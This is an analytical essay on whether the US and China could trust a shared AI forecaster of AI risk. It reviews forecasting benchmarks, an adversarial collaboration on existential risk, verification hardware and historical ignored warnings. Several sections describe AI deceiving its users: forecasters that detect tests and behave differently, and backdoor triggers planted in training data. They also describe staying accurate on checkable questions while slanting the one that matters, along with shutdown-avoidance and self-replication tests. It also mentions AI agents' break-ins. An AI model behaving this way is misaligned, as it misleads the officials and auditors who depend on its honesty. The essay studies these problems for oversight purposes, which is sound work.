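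The models also assume that information comes from outside the competing states, whereas real governments can hide their progress, exaggerate it or spy on each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying races in which states choose what to disclose, since a state might reveal its strength to discourage a rival or conceal it to avoid provoking one. If a forecaster relied on the two governments for its data, its forecasts would depend on what they chose to disclose.

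Sharing only the helpful kinds of information would also be difficult. To estimate the capability level at which developers lose control, a forecaster would probably need test results from the best systems in both countries, and those results would show which country was ahead. The governments could have the forecaster keep the results secret and publish only the estimate. A forecast of when AI systems would reach that level would be harder to share safely, because it would also show each government how soon the race could end.

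## How accurate a forecast of AI risk can be

The race models and laboratory games gave the players correct information about the danger. Real governments would have to rely on a forecaster's estimate, and its quality would depend on the question. Anyone can check within months whether a forecaster was right about the price of oil or an AI system's score on a coding test. But if the forecast is that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, governments would have to decide what to do before they could check it. They would learn the answer only when the catastrophe happened or, if it didn't, decades after their decision.

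### What AI forecasters do well

AI systems have become very good at forecasting questions that resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

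AI seems to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In April 2026, superforecasters still led AI by 80.3 points to 75.8 on questions taken from prediction markets, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

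Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) argued in *The Copier Line* that a good score on ForecastBench's market questions may mostly reflect copying the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price with each of these questions, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by 11 August had reliably beaten it. Governments asking about loss of control would have no comparable price to copy, because nobody could collect on a bet that civilisation will collapse.

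Other competitions also show AI catching up. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its spring tournament compared a team of ten professionals with a team of leading bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals, a gap that chance could explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

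On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Rival states could presumably each afford a similar bot. But the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and its questions cover only four months.

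### Forecasting the effect of a pause

A government would want to know how likely loss of control is and how much the danger would fall if both countries paused. The second question calls for a conditional forecast, which is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters.

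Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose states will pause only after a frightening accident. An accident would reveal that the danger is 40%, and pausing would halve it. Without an accident, the danger is 10% and nobody pauses. A forecaster would correctly report a 20% danger if the states pause and 10% if they don't, and an official might wrongly conclude that pausing makes AI more dangerous.

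Researchers at the institute are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a copy of the strategy game Civilization. To separate causes from coincidences, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the results differ. They cannot do this with a real AI race, so a forecast of what a pause would achieve depends heavily on the forecaster's theory of how AI becomes dangerous.

### The poor record on AI progress

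Forecasters have done unusually badly on AI itself. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred.

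The errors have continued. Astral Codex Ten cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of mathematics problems) that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present. This method may fail for AI because its abilities have grown so quickly. But the errors are less independent than they look, because AI's abilities tend to improve together and a single mistake about the overall pace would make many forecasts wrong.

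Experts have been slow to adjust too. In 2026 the institute's regular panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster change, published a scenario in 2025 in which superintelligence arrives by about the end of 2027. The two dates are for different levels of ability, but two governments that listened to different experts could easily expect the decisive years to be decades apart.

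Measurements of current systems also have limits. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest system on its chart had already reached that level. A forecaster extending METR's trend would therefore have the least reliable data for the most capable systems.

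### Twenty quiet years

Forecasts of disaster are much harder to score than forecasts of AI progress, which prove right or wrong within a few years. Suppose one forecaster gives disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 5%. Over twenty years, the first estimate implies an 18% chance of disaster and the second a 64% chance, a difference large enough to change most governments' policies.

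If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 1% and another puts it at 5%, twenty years without a disaster would do little to show which is right. The first forecaster gives that outcome a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the second gives it 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the evidence would favour the first by only about 2.3 to 1. An official who initially trusted both equally would then be about 70% sure that the first was right. It would take about 73 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the first by 20 to 1.

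A government could choose the forecaster with the better record on other questions. But most research on forecasting skill covers geopolitical events no more than two years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a study of forecasts looking 25 years ahead, in which experts did better than simple extrapolation on some types of question but were much less accurate than in forecasts of two years or less. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often cover most of a century and concern something that has never happened.

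A single probability can also hide how little the forecaster knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. More rolls would narrow that range, but nobody can rerun the development of AI.

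A forecaster reporting in this way might tell both governments that the danger of AI was between 17% and 67%. They could both accept that range and still act differently. The government in the earlier example that would tolerate a 19% danger could point to the bottom of the range and keep racing. A single figure would look more decisive, but to produce one the forecaster would have to guess what was on the hidden sides.

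### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's 2022 tournament gave specialists and superforecasters four months to exchange arguments, with incentives to share their best ones. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits that explanation.

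Some readers thought the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments, so Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. Both groups became good at explaining the opposing case.

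Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
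| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate contributed little to the small convergence on the main question. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, a development outside the project. Reaching 2100 safely would not settle the argument. The final forecasts were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group, so a safe outcome would be only about 1.25 times as likely under the sceptics' forecast as under the worried group's.

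The groups agreed almost exactly about how capable AI would become. They disagreed about how soon its abilities would far exceed people's, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A shared forecast of AI's capabilities would therefore not have settled most of their dispute.

These differences came from the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to put people in similar danger. They also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. The groups lacked the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires, so honest discussion would not necessarily lead them to agree.

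The two groups also disagreed about the value of restraint. The worried group put the chance of an enforced international pause of at least six months by 2030 at 5%, and the sceptics put it at 3%. The worried group estimated a 9% chance of catastrophe if the pause happened and about 22% if it didn't. The sceptics' estimate barely changed, from 0.10% without a pause to 0.09% with one.

None of the participants was negotiating for a country, and the researchers paid them to understand one another. Officials would face the same difficulties and would also have secrets to keep and positions to defend. The result therefore makes it seem less likely that sharing evidence alone would bring rival governments to the same estimate. But the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and 22 participants are too few to show how experts in general would behave. People do sometimes change their minds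 in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most questioned outside experts, but the two groups had no forecaster that both already trusted. Governments might simply defer to an AI forecaster with an excellent record, but the project did not test that. It found that each group would learn most if its own peers changed their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates, and for the worried group it was whether five named researchers who work on keeping AI under control would lower theirs. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the worried group's forecast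 would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. Chinese officials might likewise need to hear about the danger from Chinese scientists.

Agreement on policy may not require agreement on the size of the risk. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. A government that will accept a risk of up to 5% doesn't need to know whether the true risk is 20% or 60%, since both exceed its limit, but a government that will accept up to 25% does.

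### Agreeing on warning signs

Forecasters can also predict events that would come before a disaster. Suppose the two forecasters from the twenty-year example agree that AI systems are likely to escape from their developers on a small scale before one causes a catastrophe. The first gives such an escape a 10% chance each year and the second gives it 40%. If one happens in the first year, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 4 to 1. If five years pass without one, the evidence favours the first by about 7.6 to 1. If they tracked only catastrophes, they would need 49 years without one to get evidence that strong.

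The participants in the 2023 project proposed about 250 questions of this kind. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. If it happened, the sceptics would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, while the worried group would keep theirs at 25%. Averaging over both possibilities, Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

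Part of the reason is mathematical, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out. If one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. The sceptics also thought most of the alarming events were very unlikely, so they did not expect to learn much by 2030. Several warning signs together might have a larger effect, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

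The wording of a warning sign matters a great deal. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power and protect themselves. Yet when the researchers asked whether scientists would publish at least four demonstrations of this by 2030, the median participant in each group said the answer would not change their forecast. One participant complained that everything depended on who judged the demonstrations. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless event that technically counts.

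Two governments would therefore need to agree beforehand on the test, the judges and what each result would mean. Otherwise each could interpret an incident to suit its existing view. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were the kind of real event that the sceptics said they found more persuasive than theory, but the United States and China had announced no agreement on what they would conclude about the danger from such an event.

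If rival states agreed on a test for dangerous capabilities, they would not need to agree on the chance of catastrophe. They could decide that any system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown was too dangerous to develop further, and each state could test its own systems. This would give them something like the known threshold that made cooperation easier in the climate experiments. But a system that detected the test might pass it and then behave differently in use.

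## Whether two rival governments could trust the same AI forecaster

An AI system that can tell when it is being tested could mislead the governments that consult it as well as the engineers who test it. A sceptic can therefore accept that a forecaster has an excellent record and still reject its estimate of the danger from AI. Anyone who wanted to deceive a rival would make the forecaster accurate on every question the rival could check, to earn its trust, and slant only the answer that mattered. If an American forecaster warned Beijing that a race was too dangerous, Chinese officials would notice that the warning suited the country in the lead. Shulman described a domestic version of this problem to 80,000 Hours, in which a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and has reason to doubt an answer that favours OpenAI.

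The forecaster's developer also knows much more about it than its users do. The developer chose the training data, saw how earlier versions behaved and decided which version to release. A developer can also train a model to behave normally until a particular word or situation triggers different behavior.

Whoever supplies the data can slant the answer too, even if the forecaster is honest. Suppose a developer has run 1,000 tests of whether its AI systems can break out of a sealed computer, and they broke out 100 times. If it hands over the records of only 500 tests, including 10 escapes, the forecaster will estimate the escape rate at 2% instead of 10%.

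### What a good record leaves out

The obvious check is to score the forecaster on questions that have already resolved. Here are the Brier scores (the squared gap between forecast and result, so lower is better) of an honest forecast and a slanted one when the true probability of a disaster is 20%.

| Forecast | Score if the disaster happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
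| Slanted: 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

Four times out of five there is no disaster, and the slanted forecast gets the better score. The honest forecast is better on average, but only by 0.0225. In a record of 200 questions, one slanted answer would worsen the average score by about 0.0001, too little to notice. Suppose the forecaster slanted every question of this kind by the same amount. An auditor comparing it with an honest forecaster would need roughly 110 results to be reasonably sure that the gap was more than luck, and governments will not have that many AI races to score.

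Auditors can collect results faster by asking about the past. For example, they could ask a model trained only on text written before 2022 what happened in 2022 and 2023. Shulman warns that this works less well for large events, because there is only one history. If training corrects a model's forecast of the 2008 recession, the model also learns about unemployment and health in those years, so its answers on those subjects no longer test its foresight. A developer who wanted an impressive record could also deliberately add the answers to the training data. A suspicious government would do better to test the forecaster on events that have not happened yet, or on its own unpublished records.

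Another check is whether the forecaster's answers are consistent. Suppose it puts the chance of a race at 60%, and the chance of losing control at 20% if there is a race and 2% if there isn't. Its overall estimate of losing control should then be 12.8%. If it gives 5%, at least one of the four answers is wrong. Shulman also suggests reversing the interested parties in a question. An auditor could attribute alarming test results to an American company, then attribute the same results to a Chinese one. If the estimates differ, the forecaster's maker should have to explain why.

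A careful deception could pass these tests. If the maker lowered the 20% figure to 6% and the overall estimate to 4.4%, the answers would be consistent with each other. Shulman would therefore test the rules by training an AI to lie and seeing whether it could get a false answer past them. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried something similar with computer code. They had the model GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws, then tested ways of getting useful programs from it without letting the flaws through. Their methods helped but did not catch every flaw.

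### What each government would have to trust

Two governments could share a forecaster in several ways, and each way asks them to trust something different.

| Design | What each government has to trust |
|---|---|
| Both countries train one system together | The common training data, and its own ability to find anything hidden in it |
| Each country trains a system and they compare answers | Its own system, and the rival's report of what the other system answered |
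| A third party runs one system | The third party's staff, computers and independence |
| Experts from both countries form a panel and use AI tools | Its own experts, and the other experts' freedom to speak honestly |

To train one system together, the governments would first agree on the training data. Each would keep a copy of the data, the training program and the finished weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Either government could then repeat the training on its own computers and check whether it got the same weights. Chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the engineers would have to fix the order of the calculations.

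Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, compared this to two people compiling the same source code and checking that they get the same program. Shulman thought Wiblin was too optimistic. People have planted weaknesses in open-source software even though anyone could read the code, and China or Russia could not find every weakness in a product as large as Windows. Repeating the training shows that the weights came from the agreed data, but the data could still contain a few documents that teach the model a secret password. Keeping more records helps because it gives a saboteur more chances to slip up. Shulman also mentioned training the model further to override any hidden habits, or letting several models vote.

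If both governments held the forecaster's weights, each could run its own copy on computers with no outside connection, where the rival could not see its questions or change the answers. With the same settings, both copies would give the same answer to the same question, so each government could check the other's claims about the forecaster's answers. But each could also search the weights in private for weaknesses to exploit.

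Joint training has other risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint work can reveal secrets, improve a rival's AI, or let one partner plant a backdoor in what they build. They think rivals are best suited to cooperate on research into verification and shared protocols. If they are right, Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on how to audit a forecaster than to build one together.

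If each country trained its own forecaster, neither would have to search a foreign system for hidden passwords. Agreement would also be good evidence, provided the forecasters did not make the same mistakes. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a kind of AI is dangerous, and each forecaster is right 80% of the time. If both independently call it dangerous, the official should be about 94% sure. If one forecaster learned its answers from the other, the second opinion adds nothing and the official should be only 80% sure.

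Comparing answers also requires both governments to report them honestly. Beijing could get an estimate of 20% from its own system and announce 40% to frighten Washington into slowing down. The governments could reduce this risk by sealing their answers and opening them together, or by letting each other ask the systems follow-up questions. A government could still seal a false answer, but it would have to do so without knowing its rival's figure.

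### How American and Chinese models differ

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how far Chinese and American models already disagree. The researchers put questions about seven US–China disputes to five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one, and collected 19,712 responses. Some models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so the researchers asked every question in two opposite forms. For instance, they asked whether a formal American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then asked the reverse. A model that agreed with both got a neutral score.

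Scores ran from −2, fully favouring China, to +2, fully favouring the United States. All five Chinese models leaned towards China, averaging −0.75, and the result was statistically clear for four of them. The American models fell on both sides of neutral, averaging +0.12. The gap between the two groups was 0.14 on the role of the dollar but 1.50 on Taiwan. ByteDance's model often chose the neutral answer on the most contested subjects, including about 80% of the time on China's Belt and Road programme of overseas investment, so whether a model takes sides can also depend on the topic.

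Language mattered about as much as nationality. Every model moved towards China when the researchers switched from English to Mandarin, by an average of 0.84, while switching to Portuguese moved the models by only 0.12. Guey and colleagues think the models' training text is the likely cause, though they did not test this directly. Two governments could therefore ask identical copies of one model the same question in their own languages and get different answers. They would need to agree on a language, or ask in both and investigate any difference.

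These were questions of opinion, and a model that favours China on Taiwan might still estimate the chance of losing control of AI fairly. Its bias would matter more in forecasting whether an AI race would lead to a war over Taiwan. A model's nationality is also a poor guide to other kinds of bias. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that, among an older group of models giving advice in imaginary crises, those most inclined to recommend escalation were a small Llama model from America's Meta and a Qwen model from China's Alibaba. The models barely differed in how willing they were to recommend cooperation. An audit of four models, *Do language models favor their home countries?*, found that China's DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

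### The Shanghai tests

Separate assessments have reached increasingly similar conclusions about what today's AI systems can do. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 Chinese and Western models for seven kinds of extreme risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. For each risk, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which developers should suspend work on a model or stop using it.

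No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. Some models that reason step by step crossed it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 422* (2025) that these findings "rhyme" with those of Western laboratories. He found an almost one-to-one overlap between the risks in the Shanghai report and those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google study before releasing a model. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, later summarised Clark as saying that the results were similar to his company's. But Clark was comparing the report with Western work in general,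 and he considered two of its experiments poorly designed. He thought a test of honesty under pressure mostly measured flattery, and a test of whether models hide their abilities mostly measured how well they follow instructions.

The Shanghai researchers also relied partly on others' work. They used Inspect, a testing program from the British government's AI Security Institute, and copied the set-up of one experiment from Anthropic and Redwood Research. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but a flaw in them would mislead both countries in the same way. Agreement would be more convincing if each country had designed its tests separately, or if each had tried to find flaws in the other's.

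Some of the results look independent of national loyalty. Clark reports that the Shanghai researchers found the greatest risk of uncontrolled self-replication in Alibaba's Qwen models, which are Chinese. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a similar case. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, compared the safety of 47 models, while Adam Gleave of the American group FAR.AI studied how easily people could get around models' safeguards. Both ranked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models safest, with Chinese models generally behind. A Chinese group has no obvious reason to invent a finding that embarrasses Chinese companies, so American officials can give it more weight.

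These matching results cover only what models could do in tests at the time, not how likely a future catastrophe is, but they could support the kind of agreed capability limit described earlier. The Shanghai laboratory has continued the work, and its updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five areas of risk. In March 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, called for countries to explore recognising one another's test results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. He spoke as chair of a Chinese group that writes AI safety standards.

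### Referees and panels

A neutral referee would avoid many of these comparisons. It could run one forecaster, take questions from both governments, and give both the answer at the same time. It could also keep the maker's engineers away from the system and let each government audit it at random. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely hard to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust to inspect their AI work. A small neutral country might have no stake in who wins, but either government could pressure it, and it would probably have to start with an American or Chinese model.

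Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider using an AI inspector that both sides trust, an idea that Forethought also raised. A government could erase a copy of an AI inspector after the inspection, whereas human inspectors remember what they have seen. Such an inspector would be very useful, but Scher and Thiergart say it depends on favourable developments in AI, and the governments would first have to find a way to trust it.

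A panel of people would be slower but easier to start. Washington and Beijing could each appoint experts to run their own country's AI tools, compare the answers and publish a joint range. If the estimates differed, the panel could have each tool list the assumptions behind its estimate, then work out which difference mattered most. Each government would hear the result from people it had chosen, and neither would have to hand over a model's weights. The experts could still face pressure to defend a national position, and even without such pressure, eight weeks of discussion in the 2023 project barely changed participants' views.

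Face-to-face meetings also give each side evidence that a forecasting system cannot. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the two countries can benefit from talking about AI safety without trusting each other's intentions. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who claim to take a risk very seriously, but a detailed conversation often shows whether someone has thought hard about a problem and worked on a solution. Americans could then be more confident that the Chinese understood the danger, though not that they would act on it.

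The experts would have to withhold some information. Singer says that neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. Sheehan would judge each exchange by whether it helps safety much more than it helps a rival's AI. For example, he thinks Americans would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

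### Using secrets without revealing them

Much of the evidence a forecaster needs is secret. Neither government would want to tell the other how capable its unreleased systems were, how fast they were improving, or how often they had escaped from a test. Yet these facts could change the estimate greatly. In the earlier example of two secret tests, two alarming results raised the right estimate from 10% to 50%, but a forecaster that saw neither would still give 10%.

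Secure computation calculates an answer from several people's data without showing them one another's data. For example, three companies can use a simple version to find out how many escapes they have had in total. The first company has had 4, so it adds a secret number, say 700, and passes 704 to the second. The second adds its 7 and passes on 711. The third adds its 2 and returns 713 to the first, which subtracts 700 and announces 13. They all learn the total, but none learns another company's count unless two of them work together. More advanced methods can handle any calculation, but running a large AI model this way takes far more computing power than running it normally.

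Special hardware would be faster. Some of Nvidia's AI chips already have a sealed area that keeps data encrypted so that no one outside can read it. Two governments could approve a program, load their secret files into that area, and receive only the forecast. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand a determined attack by a state.

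Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement, in which each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitored everything going in and out. This processor could sign a statement that the chip had run the approved program, and the other government could check the signature. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. Both governments could read the full design and would watch the factories where the parts were made, so they would be trusting a machine they had inspected instead of a third party.

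Nobody has yet built the full system. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but they expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, though early ones might be less secure. For now, governments could use a slower method and send inspectors to a guarded data centre that both sides had checked. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology, but they call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

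Even a perfectly secure machine would leave two problems. One is that its answer can reveal a secret. In the example of the two tests, suppose Washington's result was alarming. Washington then knows that Beijing's result was also alarming if the forecaster gives 50%, or reassuring if it gives 10%. The forecaster could reveal less by using many pieces of data from each side and giving only a broad range, but a broad range is less useful to a government deciding whether to stop.

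The other problem is that the machine cannot check whether the data is true. A government could load false test results into the sealed area, where secrecy would make them harder for its rival to spot. Inspectors might catch this by repeating a few of the tests in the guarded data centre. Scher and Thiergart also recommend staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can expose many kinds of false claim without new technology.

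### When a forecast changes what happens

Even an honest forecaster with complete data could be wrong, because governments can make a forecast wrong by acting on it. In the example at the start, a state would stop racing if its rival also stopped, once the danger from a race passed about 13%. Suppose the danger from a race is 20%, and both governments trust each other to pause whenever the forecast is above 13%. Then any number the forecaster announces will be wrong, because the governments will pause and remove the danger if the number is above 13%, and otherwise they will race and face a danger of 20%.

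The problem is milder if governments respond gradually. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of a pause by 2.5 points. A forecast of 20% would make a pause 50% likely, so the actual danger would be 10%. A forecast of about 13.3% would be correct, because it would make a pause one-third likely and leave a danger of 13.3%. But an official who read it as the danger of racing, which is 20%, would underestimate that danger by a third.

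The forecaster can avoid this confusion by giving separate estimates for a race and for a pause, although AI systems have so far been weaker at conditional questions. It would put the danger at 20% if the countries race and almost zero if they pause, and neither figure would change when the governments chose.

A forecast of what the rival will do is harder to separate from its effects. In the same example, each state preferred to hold back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would. If a forecaster trusted by both governments forecast a 90% chance of mutual restraint, both would hold back, and if it forecast a 90% chance of a race, both would race. Its Brier score would be an excellent 0.01 in either case, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that the forecast had in effect determined what they did. The forecaster's maker could use this to cause or prevent a race without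 anyone ever finding an error in its forecasts.

The two governments could limit that power by asking the forecaster only about the technology and judging each other's intentions themselves. They would still have trouble checking the accuracy of its most important forecast. If they paused because it gave a 20% chance of disaster and nothing went wrong, nobody would learn whether the race would have ended in disaster, and officials who had wanted to continue could call the warning a false alarm.

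## How leaders have treated warnings they did not want

Leaders often dismiss a warning long before anyone can know whether it was a false alarm. They have dismissed warnings even from their own intelligence services, which they had more reason to trust than a machine built by a rival. A leader may disbelieve the warning, or he may believe it and still do nothing because acting would require too great a sacrifice or seem useless. He may also press the forecasters for a different answer. Outsiders can struggle to tell which of these has happened, as they can in disputes between states. A better forecaster would help mainly when a leader doesn't believe the warning.

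### Stalin and the German invasion

Germany took the Soviet Union by surprise when it invaded on 22 June 1941. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, reports that by one count Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings from all over Europe and even from Japan. Agents working for Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, reported on the German plans right up to the attack.

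The evidence was strong, though less clear than the number suggests. Some of the German troop movements in 1940 may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Churchill and Roosevelt also tried to warn Stalin, but he had no particular reason to trust either. Britain was at war with Germany and would gain a powerful ally if the Soviet Union entered the war.

Stalin was certain that Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain, and the Germans ran a deception campaign to reinforce that belief. Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler told Stalin that German troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. In them, Hitler promised "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack. Steury acknowledges that some historians may doubt the letters are genuine. If genuine, they would help explain how Stalin could see an army gathering on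 his border and not expect a war.

A leader who suspects that warnings are part of a plot can discount almost any number of them. Suppose he puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and each warning is twice as likely to reach him if an attack is coming as if it is not. Four independent warnings should raise his estimate to 64%. If he thinks all four repeat one British rumour, they count as a single warning and his estimate rises only to 18%. If he thinks the British would spread the rumour whatever Germany was planning, his estimate stays at 10%.

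Stalin's officials also had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered after suppressing or altering reports that contradicted Stalin's views.

Disbelief may not fully explain Stalin's response to warnings of a German attack. He let German aircraft fly deep into Soviet territory to avoid anything Germany could call a provocation. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whom Steury cites, argues that Stalin was using the peace to rebuild his army. A leader who thought war was possible but hoped to delay it might have behaved much the same way.

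Hitler's intelligence services had badly underestimated the Soviet army. In 1942 he told the Finnish leader Carl Gustav Mannerheim that if anyone had said a country had 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. But he added that he would have invaded anyway, though the decision would have been harder. If he meant it, an accurate forecast would have shown him that the war would be much more dangerous, but would not have persuaded him to avoid it.

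### Russia's plan to invade Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American and British intelligence concluded that Russia might be about to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, describes how they tried to convince their allies. The CIA and Britain's MI6 sent memos to Kyiv at the end of October. In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the heads of NATO's intelligence services in Brussels, but most of them were sceptical.

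Satellites showed tens of thousands of Russian troops moving towards the border. Intercepted messages described preparations that made little sense without an invasion, and Russia was building up its reserves. But in December the Americans lacked solid evidence that President Vladimir Putin had decided to go ahead. By January they also knew of plans to seize an airport outside Kyiv and to kill President Volodymyr Zelenskiy.

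French and German officials also saw Russia's troop build-up but took it for a bluff. France's ambassador to Ukraine, Etienne de Poncins, said that both sides had the same information about the troops but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". A British defence intelligence official thought the French and Germans had started by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't.

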